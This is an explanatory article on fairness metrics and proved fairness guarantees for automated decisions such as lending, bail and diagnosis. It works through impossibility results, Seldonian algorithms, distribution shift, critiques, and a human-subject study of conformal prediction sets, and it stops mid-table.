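# Fairness guarantees for automated decision systems: whether they help people decide, who understands them, and what affected people want

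## What is a fairness guarantee, and who is asked to judge it?

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people, usually from patterns in past data. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Past data may reflect discrimination, and a system that learns from such data can repeat it. Researchers have therefore defined fairness metrics, formulas that compare how a system treats different groups or similar individuals. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts that researchers had already proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, and had shown that the definitions could not all hold at once.

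A fairness criterion is a metric that someone has adopted as a requirement, after settling which groups it covers and how large a gap between them is tolerable. A fairness guarantee is a proved statement that a system meets a criterion under stated assumptions, usually with a stated probability. People in different positions still have to judge whether the criterion was the right one. The decision-maker is the person or organisation that chooses, runs or acts on the system. Decision subjects are the people the system makes decisions about. Affected people include decision subjects and others whose lives the decisions change, such as their families.

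### A lender and two groups

Suppose a lender, the decision-maker, has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 60 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 30 would. The lender's system can't know in advance which applicants would repay, so it estimates each one's chances from records of earlier loans. It overestimates some applicants' chances and underestimates others'.

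| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Applicants who would default | 40 | 70 |
| Repayers approved | 48 | 24 |
| Defaulters approved | 4 | 7 |
| Approved, as a share of all applicants | 52% | 31% |
| Approved, as a share of repayers | 80% | 80% |
| Approved, as a share of defaulters | 10% | 10% |
| Repayers, as a share of those approved | 92% | 77% |

Under demographic parity, the lender approves the same share of each group. Here it approves 52% of A and 31% of B, a gap of 21 percentage points. Some analysts instead divide the lower rate by the higher, which gives about 0.6. That is well below the threshold in the four-fifths rule from US employment discrimination law, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026).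 Hardt, Price and Srebro object in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. A lender with perfect foresight would also violate demographic parity if it approved exactly the 60 and the 30 who will repay.

Hardt and his co-authors proposed two alternatives that account for the eventual outcome. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group. The lender meets this condition because it approves 80% of them in both groups (48 of 60 in A and 24 of 30 in B). Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default. The lender meets that too, since it approves 10% of them in both groups (4 of 40 in A and 7 of 70 in B).

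*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defined predictive parity for the risk scores that courts use. For loans, it holds when the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. Here the shares are 92% in A (48 of 52) and 77% in B (24 of 31), so the criterion fails, and an approval is weaker evidence of creditworthiness in B than in A.

Some metrics concern individuals. Consistency measures how close the prediction for each person is to the average prediction for the people most similar to them. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026), for instance, uses the five nearest neighbours. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), holds when the decision about a person would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Consistency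 requires the applicants' details and a measure of similarity, and counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of how group membership shapes the rest of a person's record, so the table is not enough to compute either one.

The table also shows whether refused applicants would have repaid, which real lenders mostly don't know. Hardt and colleagues caution that the outcome data their criteria rely on may be missing, unreliable or biased.

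### Why the lender cannot satisfy every metric

The lender cannot meet all four group metrics while 60% of A and 30% of B repay. Even with perfect predictions, it would fail demographic parity. A group's overall approval rate is the average of the rates for repayers (80%) and defaulters (10%), weighted by the group's shares of each. The lender therefore approves 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52% of A and 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31% of B. The gap disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if the lender approves repayers and defaulters equally often, in which case its decisions carry no information about who will repay.

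Predictive parity runs into a related obstacle. Chouldechova derived an identity that ties it to the error rates. Let p be the share of a group that would repay and v the share of its approved applicants who repay. Then:

share of defaulters approved = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × share of repayers approved

If v is the same in both groups and p is not, the two approval shares cannot both be equal across the groups. Suppose the lender keeps v at 92% in B as well and still approves 24 of B's repayers. It can then accept only 2 defaulters there, which is 3% of B's defaulters against 10% of A's, so equalized odds fails. Equal opportunity still holds, but only if the lender learns to recognise defaulters much better in B than in A. If it only raises the approval threshold for B, it will turn away repayers too.

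Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that scores can meet three fairness conditions at once only when prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group has the predicted outcome. The first condition is calibration, which requires, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who are given a 70% chance of the outcome turn out to have it. The second is that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who do not have it also receive the same average score in each group. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a human loan officer as well as to software.

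Matsui Smola and Smola considered three properties a score might have: the same distribution in both groups, the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning in both groups. They showed that when base rates differ, no useful score short of a perfect one has even two of these properties. The third property is stricter than predictive parity, which concerns only approved applicants. Our lender could meet both demographic parity and predictive parity by approving 27 repayers and 3 defaulters in each group. But 33 of the 70 people it refused in A would have repaid, against 3 of the 70 in B, so a refusal would mean very different things in the two groups. They also proved that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness, because as long as the two groups' data differ, a system can meet every criterion on the list and still violate another.

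These results are less restrictive if a criterion allows some gap between groups. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) show in *The Possibility of Fairness* that with a small margin of error, many models come close to both equal error rates and predictive parity, even when base rates differ moderately. They found such models on five real-world datasets. A margin of six percentage points would be enough for our lender. If it approved 24 repayers and 3 defaulters in B, 89% of those approved would repay (92% in A), and it would approve 4% of defaulters (10% in A). It would again have to spot defaulters better in B, and it would be further from demographic parity than before, approving 27% of applicants in B and 52% in A. But Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the data must approach equal base rates or perfect prediction. Someone therefore has to choose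 the size of the permitted gap, which matters as much as the choice of metric.

### Why the choice is a value judgement

The best-known dispute over this choice concerned COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that its score satisfied predictive parity. Both findings were bias tests, which measure a metric on particular data. Both were correct, but the two sides disagreed about which metric should count. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with predictive parity had to produce unequal error rates.

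Mathematics cannot settle that. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a software package for fairness testing, attributes such conflicts to different understandings of fairness. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) adds that the statistical criteria ignore context and so give little help in judging which trade-offs are acceptable. Knowing how the decision will be used does help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts a detention decision, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended, with a screening test that only triggers a second look. Equal false-positive rates matter most for detention, while for screening the concern may be the people the test misses.

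People's interests in a loan decision divide in a similar way. An applicant in B who would repay has good reason to care about equal opportunity. The lender wants an approval to carry the same risk whoever receives it, which is closer to predictive parity. Someone who thinks B repays less often because of past exclusion may distrust both criteria, since they take the repayment rates as given, and may prefer demographic parity.

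Fairness rules also affect a lender's profit. Hardt and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 to calculate what a lender would earn under different rules, assuming that a loan is profitable if the borrower has more than an 82% chance of not defaulting. The lender kept 99.3% of the maximum profit with one threshold for all races, 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. Equalized odds reduces profit more than equal opportunity because the lender must classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. Under both of these criteria, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, the lender bears the cost of poor prediction. They consider this an advantage because the lender can pay for better prediction and applicants cannot, though a shareholder might see it differently.

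Some scholars think one metric is right. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, by one of the three people who proved the 2016 theorem, reviews their arguments. The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that only calibration bears on fairness. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that calibration concerns beliefs, whereas fairness concerns actions, and she would compare the ratio of the two kinds of error in each group. Our lender does badly on her measure even though it satisfies equalized odds exactly. It wrongly refuses 12 people and makes 4 bad loans in group A, but wrongly refuses 6 people and makes 7 bad loans in group B, as if it weighed the two mistakes differently in each group. Each argument rests on a moral premise that an opponent may reject.

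### Three claims a tool can make

Suppose the lender, a regulator and some applicants have nevertheless agreed on equal opportunity with a gap of at most five points. Perhaps they did so through co-design, in which the people who will use a system or be affected by it help design it. A software vendor then tells them that its tool is fair by this criterion. They need to find out which of three claims the vendor is making.

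A fairness claim may report a measured score. "On last year's applications the system approved 80% of repayers in both groups" is a bias test result that describes only last year's applications. With only 30 repayers in group B, another 30 from the same population could easily have produced 70% or 90%. Bias tests are most useful for finding problems. A journalist or an advocacy group can run one with only decisions, outcomes and group membership, as ProPublica did. Hardt and colleagues recommend this use and warn against treating a good score as proof of fairness. They construct two cases with identical statistics. The score depends on race itself in one case and on something like income in the other, and no test of this kind can distinguish them.

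The vendor may instead have constrained the training, so that the algorithm looks for the most accurate model whose gap on the training data stays within a set bound. In the method described in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026), the algorithm repeatedly raises the penalty on whichever constraint the model violates most, and computes all averages over the training set. Documentation sometimes calls this a guarantee. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets for bias-mitigation methods, labels a closely related tool "Guaranteed Group Fairness" and states that the gap will be at most twice the bound the user enters. A lender that wants a gap of at most five points should therefore enter two and a half, and should still ask which data the guarantee applies to.

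The question matters because classifiers that are fair on their training data are often less fair on new data. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) ask whether a classifier trained to 80% parity will keep it on new cases, and answer "not quite". *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) reports a task with 16 regional constraints, some based on very little data, where violations ranged from 0 to 0.095 in training and from 0.075 to 0.19 on test data. Training and test results were much closer on larger datasets. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with three fairness methods on the COMPAS data, with gender as the group. All four were less fair in testing than in training, especially when data were scarce,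 and in some cases a fairness method doubled the difference. These studies all measured the fairness of trained models, most of them corrected for bias, and none tested a proved guarantee. In a deliberation, a training constraint is mainly useful to the lender's own analysts, who can build several candidate models and show the other participants how many more bad loans or refusals each criterion would bring.

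A fairness guarantee in the strict sense covers people who have not yet applied. For this lender, it might be that, with at least 95% probability, the training procedure yields a system whose approval rates for future repayers in A and B differ by no more than five percentage points, provided that future applicants come from the same population as the data. Proved bounds of this kind are familiar for accuracy, but *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) notes that most of them do not cover fairness. Researchers have proved some fairness bounds for training-constraint methods. Seldonian algorithms, which return a model only if it passes a statistical test of the chosen fairness criterion, are built around such guarantees.

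A regulator could use such a statement to decide whether to let the lender switch the system on, before any applicant is harmed by a mistake. The applicants' representatives could use it to hold the lender to the five points they negotiated, though they would first want to check the assumption about future applicants. The statement is much less useful to a group still arguing about which fairness criterion to use, because the lender could seek an equally valid proof for demographic parity and approve different people.

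## How is a guarantee proved, and what does it leave out?

One way to prove a fairness guarantee is to hold back part of the data, test the finished model on it, and calculate how much the result could differ for future cases. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) introduced algorithms that do this in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They called them Seldonian algorithms, after Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon.

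### From a stated harm to a tested model

The user starts by writing the unwanted behaviour as a function, g, which gives a number for any model. A number above zero means that the model does more harm than the user will tolerate. If the lender wants approval rates in groups A and B to differ by no more than 10 percentage points, the function is:

g(model) = |approval rate in A − approval rate in B| − 0.10

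The user also chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of ending up with a model for which g is above zero. The promise is then:

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the training algorithm, and a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns when run on D. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm must have at least a 95% chance of returning something within the limit. The user doesn't have to know the value of g for any particular model, since the algorithm estimates it from the data.

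*Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) describes software in which users assemble such formulas on screen. One example is `abs((PR | [Male]) − (PR | [Female])) − 0.15 ≤ 0`, where PR is the rate of positive decisions. The software offers five ready-made fairness constraints, and users can add others, each with its own δ. Each guarantee covers only one constraint, so two constraints guaranteed at 95% each may hold together with a probability of only 90%.

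The algorithm next splits the data in two. The version that Thomas and colleagues built for predicting numbers such as grades uses 20% of the records to choose a model and 80% to test it. The algorithm uses the smaller part to search for the most accurate model that is likely to pass the test. A model that barely meets the limit on those records could easily miss it on the others, so the search leaves some slack. One version does this by doubling the margin of error that the final test will use.

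The final step is the safety test. The algorithm calculates an upper bound on g from the held-out records. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the model, and otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The test must use separate records because the search tends to select models that look fair by accident on the data used to find them. The proof covers only this step. It shows that the probability of the test passing an unfair model is at most δ, whatever model the search proposes.

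An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy the guarantee but be useless, so designers also have to make that result rare. The message can appear either because data are scarce or because the user has asked for something impossible, such as satisfying several of the conflicting metrics at once. To help tell these cases apart, the toolkit can plot how often the algorithm returns a model as the dataset grows. If the curve rises, the problem is probably a shortage of data. In a demonstration with invented house prices, the algorithm began returning models at about 1,000 records.

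### The lender's test in numbers

Hoeffding's inequality turns a measured rate into a statement about the true one. It requires independent cases and a known range of values, but nothing about how the values are spread within that range. Score each approval as 1 and each refusal as 0. With m cases, the chance that the measured approval rate misses the true rate by more than t in a given direction is at most e^(−2mt²). Setting this equal to a tolerated risk α gives the margin of error:

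t = √( ln(1/α) / 2m )

Suppose the lender's candidate model approves 46% of A and 42% of B in the held-out data, a gap of 0.04. Each rate could be too high or too low, so there are four possible errors. The lender divides δ = 0.05 equally among them, so α is 0.0125. With 1,000 held-out cases per group, t is about 0.047. The errors in the two groups could add up, so the upper bound on the gap is 0.04 + 2 × 0.047, or about 0.134. This is over the limit of 0.10, so the algorithm rejects the model.

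| Held-out cases per group | Margin of error for each rate | Upper bound on the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.134 | No Solution Found |
| 2,435 | 0.030 | 0.100 | Model returned |
| 5,000 | 0.021 | 0.082 | Model returned |

The measured gap is the same in all three rows and only the strength of the evidence differs, so the refusal at 1,000 cases does not mean that the model is unfair. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

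Stricter criteria require more data. The five-point limit on equal opportunity in the earlier example counts only repayers. Even if the candidate model showed no gap, the test would need about 3,500 held-out repayers in each group. Since 30% of B would repay, the lender would need about 11,700 applicants from B with known outcomes. With a measured gap of two points, it would need about 32,500. A small lender, or any lender testing a small minority group, may not have enough data for this kind of proof.

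Thomas and colleagues therefore also built versions that use Student's t-test, which estimates the spread from the data and gives narrower margins. With 1,000 cases per group, the lender's bound would be about 0.08 and the model would pass. But the t-test assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true, so the guarantee is approximate, and the developers call these algorithms quasi-Seldonian. In a simulated hiring problem, the Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 past applicants to return a model more than half the time, while the t-test version needed around 10,000. A buyer whose vendor advertises a guarantee should ask which kind of test produced it.

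### What the 5% refers to

δ concerns draws of data, not a share of people. Imagine many lenders, each with its own records from the same population and each running the same algorithm. At most about 5% of them would end up with a model over the limit. This does not mean that 5% of applicants are treated unfairly. Any particular model either meets the limit or breaks it, and if it breaks it, the excess gap affects the whole of the disadvantaged group.

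The 5% is also a share of all runs, including those that end in "No Solution Found". In an extreme case, the search always proposes a model slightly over the limit, and the test wrongly passes it 4% of the time. The guarantee holds, yet every model that reaches the public is over the limit. A regulator who sees only the models that passed should therefore ask how often the algorithm returned "No Solution Found".

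A related problem is that if a lender keeps testing new models on the same held-out records, one will eventually pass by luck. The remedy is to divide δ among the attempts, as Thomas and colleagues do in an algorithm that compares several insulin treatments. The lender has to set the number of attempts beforehand. If it tested ten candidates on its 5,000 cases per group, each would get a δ of 0.005, and the bound for the model above would rise from 0.082 to 0.092. The model would still pass.

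### The grade experiment

Thomas and colleagues tried their method on the records of 43,303 students in Brazil. They used nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's average grade, on a scale from 0 to 4, over the first three semesters of university. They compared the average prediction error for women with that for men. A negative difference means the predictions underrated women relative to men. They set the limit on this difference at 0.05 in either direction, with δ = 0.05.

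| Method | Women's average error minus men's, in grade points |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Linear regression with a weak fairness penalty | −0.26 |
| Linear regression with a strong fairness penalty | −0.04 |
| Three quasi-Seldonian versions | 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01 |

The strong penalty also kept the average gap within the limit, so a Seldonian method is not the only way to get a fair result on these data. But an analyst would have had to find the right penalty strength, and Thomas and colleagues estimated that even this setting would break the limit more than 5% of the time. The Seldonian models had slightly larger prediction errors overall than the ordinary ones.

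These results come from the t-test versions, so the guarantee is approximate. The researchers also trained each model on all the students but one, leaving out each student in turn. The training sets were almost identical, so the results measure the size of the gap well but give little evidence about how often the method fails on new samples of data.

A second experiment is more informative about that. The team predicted whether a student's average would reach 3.0, drew 250 fresh training samples at each of several sizes, and checked each model on students it had not seen. They tested two Seldonian versions, one with a full Hoeffding guarantee, and both broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials for each of five fairness criteria. Two established methods for correcting bias, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each failed on at least one criterion, and with small samples they often failed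 even on criteria they were designed for. However, the limits were generous, at 0.15 for demographic parity, 0.2 for equal opportunity and 0.35 for equalized odds, and the Seldonian versions sometimes lost accuracy or returned no model. The students used for checking also came from the same pool as those used for training, so the experiment did not test whether the limits would hold if future students differed from past ones. It also involved no admissions officers, who might have used the predictions.

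### Later extensions

Researchers have since adapted the method to other kinds of learning. *AI Safety*, a UMass web page by the framework's developers, describes a version for algorithms that learn from the results of their own decisions. The developers tested it on data about loans, reoffending and online tutoring. The *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* website lists work on corrupted training data and on computer-checked proofs of the guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same split and safety test to a method that trains models on people's judgements of their output.

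Another recent extension covers data that one organisation prepares and others use. A credit bureau might condense people's records into a set of numbers and supply these to many lenders, each of which builds its own model. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to limit the approval gap of every model that could be built on such numbers. The method trains an adversary, a model that tries to predict each person's group from the condensed record. If the best possible adversary produces only a small gap between the groups, no lender's model can produce a larger one. On three real datasets, the method kept within its limits, while six rival methods either broke them at least 10% of the time or predicted less accurately. However, the proof assumes the best possible adversary,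 and in practice the researchers can only train a good one, so a lender's model might still produce a larger gap.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate one that somebody else has trained. This limits a lender that buys a finished model. The lender could still run the safety test on the model with fresh records of its own, because the test works regardless of who trained the model. It could then accept or reject the model, but not adjust it.

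### When future applicants differ from past ones

The calculation above assumes that future applicants are drawn from the same population as the held-out records, so the guarantee may fail if that population changes. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts incomes in US states. Using a model trained on 2014 data in 2018 could both lower its accuracy and widen its demographic parity gap. A decision system can also change the population, for example if people who expect to be refused stop applying.

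A change damages some criteria more than others. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, studied the case in which the share of people with a given outcome changes within a group while everything else stays the same. For example, fewer people in B would repay the lender, but repayers' applications would look the same as before, and so would defaulters'. They proved that equalized odds and equal opportunity then carry over exactly, because both depend only on how the model treats people with the same outcome. Demographic parity and predictive parity can both change.

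Suppose the candidate model, which approved 46% of A and 42% of B, approves 70% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in A, and 84% of repayers and 24% of defaulters in B. A recession then cuts the share of B who would repay from 30% to 15% but does not change A's share. The model now approves 0.15 × 84% + 0.85 × 24% = 33% of B, so the overall approval gap grows from 4 points to 13. The gap in approval rates between repayers in the two groups is still 14 points. Although the model has not changed since it passed its test with 5,000 cases per group, it now breaks the 10-point limit.

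Asiaee and Aryan also proved that, except in special cases, a useful model cannot satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change. They propose a remedy that needs no new outcomes, in which the lender estimates the new repayment rates from incoming applications, corrects the scores, and resets the approval thresholds. People who prefer demographic parity should therefore expect the model to need regular retesting.

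*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes another method, Shifty, whose guarantee accounts for changes in a population's demographic make-up. A different mix of ages, for instance, can alter the approval gap between men and women. Shifty uses the expected make-up of the new population to calculate the upper bound, and returns the model only if the bound still meets the limit. *Input-agnostic Certified Group Fairness via Gaussian Parameter Smoothing* (2022) objects that users must know the new proportions, or at least a range for them, in advance. A bank opening a branch in a town with good census data may have this information, but is much less likely to have it before a sudden recession. Shifty can also often fail to return a model. When *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) compared several methods, Shifty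 found no solution in up to five of the ten runs at a given setting.

### Labels, groups and the people who act on the output

A guarantee that refers to outcomes also depends on how those outcomes were recorded. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict diabetes from US health survey data, using doctors' diagnoses as the outcome. People who see a doctor less often are less likely to be diagnosed, and the survey's blood tests showed that the model underestimated the risk for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

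A safety test on such data can certify that a model treats two groups equally when it doesn't. Suppose 100 people in each group have diabetes, and doctors have diagnosed 90 in one group and 60 in the other. A model flags 90% of the diagnosed people in both groups but only half of those whose diabetes is undiagnosed. Measured against the diagnoses, the gap between the groups is zero, but the model actually finds 86 of the 100 people with diabetes in the first group and 74 in the second. More data of the same kind would only narrow the test's margin of error around zero.

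The guarantee also covers only the groups named in the formula. The lender's model could approve mostly men in A and mostly women in B and still pass. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not prevent harms the user never considered. The user can add groups, but this requires more data. If the lender split A and B by sex and the largest measured gap was still 0.04, it would need about 2,820 held-out cases in each of the four groups, or about 11,300 in total instead of 4,900.

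Finally, the proof concerns the model's output, which people may not follow. If loan officers approved one in eight of the applicants whom the model refuses in A, and none in B, the gap in actual loans would be almost 11 points. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, discusses a real case from Kentucky, where introducing risk scores for bail benefited white defendants more than Black ones. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges' own discretion. Within the same county, both groups saw similar increases in release. A guarantee on the scores would not have covered this difference between counties. Forbidding people to deviate from the model's output is not an obvious solution, however. Narayanan notes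 that judges often override a score for moral reasons, such as a young defendant's lower culpability, and that in one study a tenth of judges made better predictions than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### Is the guaranteed rule the right one?

Some critics accept the mathematics but question what the proofs establish. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, argues that fairness researchers state their mathematical assumptions carefully but leave their moral ones implicit. Cooper examines two papers. In the first, researchers surveyed people to find the fairness metric that best matched public intuition, and treated the match as a reason to adopt that metric. This assumes that people judge fairness well and agree with one another, which is hard to believe given the American conflict over affirmative action. The second paper showed that collecting more details about members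 of a disadvantaged group could improve both fairness and accuracy. Cooper objects that such groups already face more surveillance than others, and that the proposal would add to it without increasing surveillance of the privileged group.

Cooper did not discuss Seldonian algorithms, but the second objection applies to them. When the test fails because B has too few records, the natural response is to collect more data about people in B. Cooper recommends stating such moral assumptions and checking how the conclusions change when the assumptions do, for example by asking how much surveillance is tolerable. Writing down g does part of this, because the user must specify which gap matters and how large it may be. But g does not record who chose the limit or what the people in B think of supplying the data.

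Chohlas-Wood and colleagues criticize the constraints themselves more directly. They assume, following medical research, that a patient benefits from diabetes screening if the risk of having the disease is above 1.5%. In their data, 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients exceed that level, so screening everyone who would benefit produces a 17-point gap in screening rates. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to use a threshold of about 1% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would undergo screening that does them more harm than good, and some Asian patients would miss screening that would benefit them. Equalizing the share of missed cases has a similar effect. A safety test that limits the gap to 10 points would reject the policy that is best for every patient, and might well certify one that harms patients in both groups.

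The example is strong because patients and doctors want the same thing and screening is not scarce. A cautious lender and a borrower it refuses have more to disagree about. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that some people may value a fairness constraint for its own sake, and their second example shows how such a constraint could reduce the total benefit. They simulated a city with a fixed budget for free rides to court, where Black residents lived further from the courthouse. The most efficient spending got 730 more people to court and gave Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving Black residents half the rides reduced the number of additional people who got to court to 710. When the researchers gave 144 Americans a choice like this, only 19% preferred the most efficient option.

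A Seldonian user can also avoid the problem by choosing a g that does not require groups to be equal. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, Thomas and colleagues defined harm as an increase in dangerously low blood sugar compared with the current treatment. Over 200 trials, their quasi-Seldonian algorithm never caused such an increase, whereas an ordinary algorithm often did, even though its designers had penalised low blood sugar. A hospital could similarly limit the share of patients in each group who miss screening they would benefit from. Such a limit would protect every group without harming one to match another, but only if the user thinks to set it.

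Narayanan's criticism is broader and harder to answer. He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its product can predict job performance at all. One video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A system like that could provably satisfy demographic parity and still be useless for choosing employees. Many of the worst cases involved people who had no way to appeal. In the Netherlands, a system that wrongly accused people of welfare fraud led to the government's resignation in 2021. Equalizing the rate of false accusations across groups would have done little to help the people it wrongly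 accused.

Narayanan also doubts that officials can state their values in advance, as a formula for g requires. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who observed that administrators usually discover what they value by comparing concrete policies. On this view, nobody knows whether 10 points is the right limit until they have seen which loans would be lost under it. Narayanan still wants institutions to develop ways of stating their goals explicitly and publicly, perhaps while they build and evaluate the model. A Seldonian tool could help with this, because a group can try several formulas and compare the resulting models, as long as the group keeps fresh data for the final test.

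The UMass developers defend their approach by arguing that doctors or managers know which outcomes are harmful but cannot be expected to know which model settings would cause them. The designer should therefore let them specify the harm, and the algorithm should avoid it. This is an advantage over software with one built-in metric, but it is less clear that doctors or managers can use this approach. They still have to express the harm as a formula, such as one for false-negative rates. When Hoag and colleagues described their toolkit, the users giving them feedback were six groups of computer science graduate students.

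An algorithm's ability to refuse to return a model is easier to defend. Ordinary training returns a model however inadequate the data are, and people may be harmed before anyone notices the problem. "No Solution Found" leaves the burden of proof with whoever wants to deploy the system. Thomas and colleagues add that refusing is safe only where an acceptable way of making decisions already exists. Suppose the lender's staff currently approve 50% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 20 points. The model's measured gap is 4 points, but 1,000 cases per group are too few to prove that its true gap is below 10. If the lender refuses the model for that reason, applicants in B still face the gap of 20. The lender could instead require proof that the model's gap is smaller than the current one, and the bound of 0.134 (13.4 points) is already enough to show that.

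## Do people make fairer decisions when a system comes with a guarantee?

A fairness guarantee usually covers only what a system recommends, so whether it helps depends on what doctors, judges or loan officers do with the recommendations. No published experiment seems to have compared people who know about a proved fairness guarantee with people who see only a fairness score or no fairness information. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that measured how fair people's decisions were when they used a system whose output had a proved guarantee for every group.

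### Guarantees for sets of answers

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses. Suppose a clinic has a model that ranks possible diagnoses for a rash, and wants sets that contain the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time. The clinic takes 99 past cases not used in training and checks where the model ranked the true diagnosis in each. If the true diagnosis was in the top two in at least 90 of these cases, the clinic can show doctors the top two for each new patient. In general, with n past cases and a tolerated error rate α, the sets must contain the true answer in at least (n + 1)(1 − α) of the past cases.

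If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 past ones, the new case is equally likely to be the easiest of the 100, the second easiest, and so on. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no harder than the 90th easiest past case, and for cases like that the top two diagnoses include the correct one. Most real versions use the model's probabilities instead of its ranking of diagnoses, so doctors get a short list when the model is confident and a longer one when it is not.

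The 90% is an average over all patients, which statisticians call marginal coverage, so the rate can be lower in some groups. Equalized coverage, which Yaniv Romano and colleagues proposed as a fairness standard in 2020, requires the sets to contain the true answer at least 90% of the time in every group. The clinic can achieve this by doing the calculation separately on each group's past cases. This fairness guarantee is proved, but it still depends on future patients resembling past ones.

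Suppose half the clinic's patients are younger and half are older, and the model is better at diagnosing the younger ones:

| True diagnosis is among the model's | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Top one | 90% | 60% |
| Top two | 97% | 83% |
| Top three | 99% | 90% |

Showing two diagnoses for every patient gives 90% coverage on average, but 97% for younger patients and 83% for older ones. To reach 90% in both groups, the clinic would give the doctor one definite suggestion for each younger patient, but three diagnoses to choose from for each older patient.

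### What people did with equalized coverage

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether this difference affects people's decisions. They recruited 600 people online, 200 for each of three tasks. In the first task, participants saw a photo of a person for one second and chose the person's occupation from 20 options. In the second, they read a short biography and chose from ten occupations. In the third, they identified which of eight emotions an actor was expressing in a recording. The groups were made up of the people in the photos, biographies and recordings, divided by apparent age in the photos and by gender in the other two tasks.

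Within each task, the researchers randomly assigned 50 participants to each of four conditions. The control group had no help. The other groups saw sets with marginal coverage, sets with equalized coverage, or sets from the average-k method, which controls average set size and has no conformal guarantee. All three methods used the same model and aimed for 90% coverage. Each participant did 20 practice trials and 50 real ones, learned the right answer after each, and earned a small bonus for every correct response.

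The researchers measured each group's benefit by dividing the odds of a correct answer with the sets by the odds without them. Their statistical model accounted for the difficulty of each item and for repeated answers from the same participant. They then divided the largest group benefit by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means that the sets helped every group equally, and a higher ratio means more disparate impact.

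| Task | Type of set | Largest coverage gap between groups, in points | Largest gap in average set size | Ratio of largest to smallest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Marginal | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photos | Equalized | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Photos | Average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Marginal | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Equalized | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
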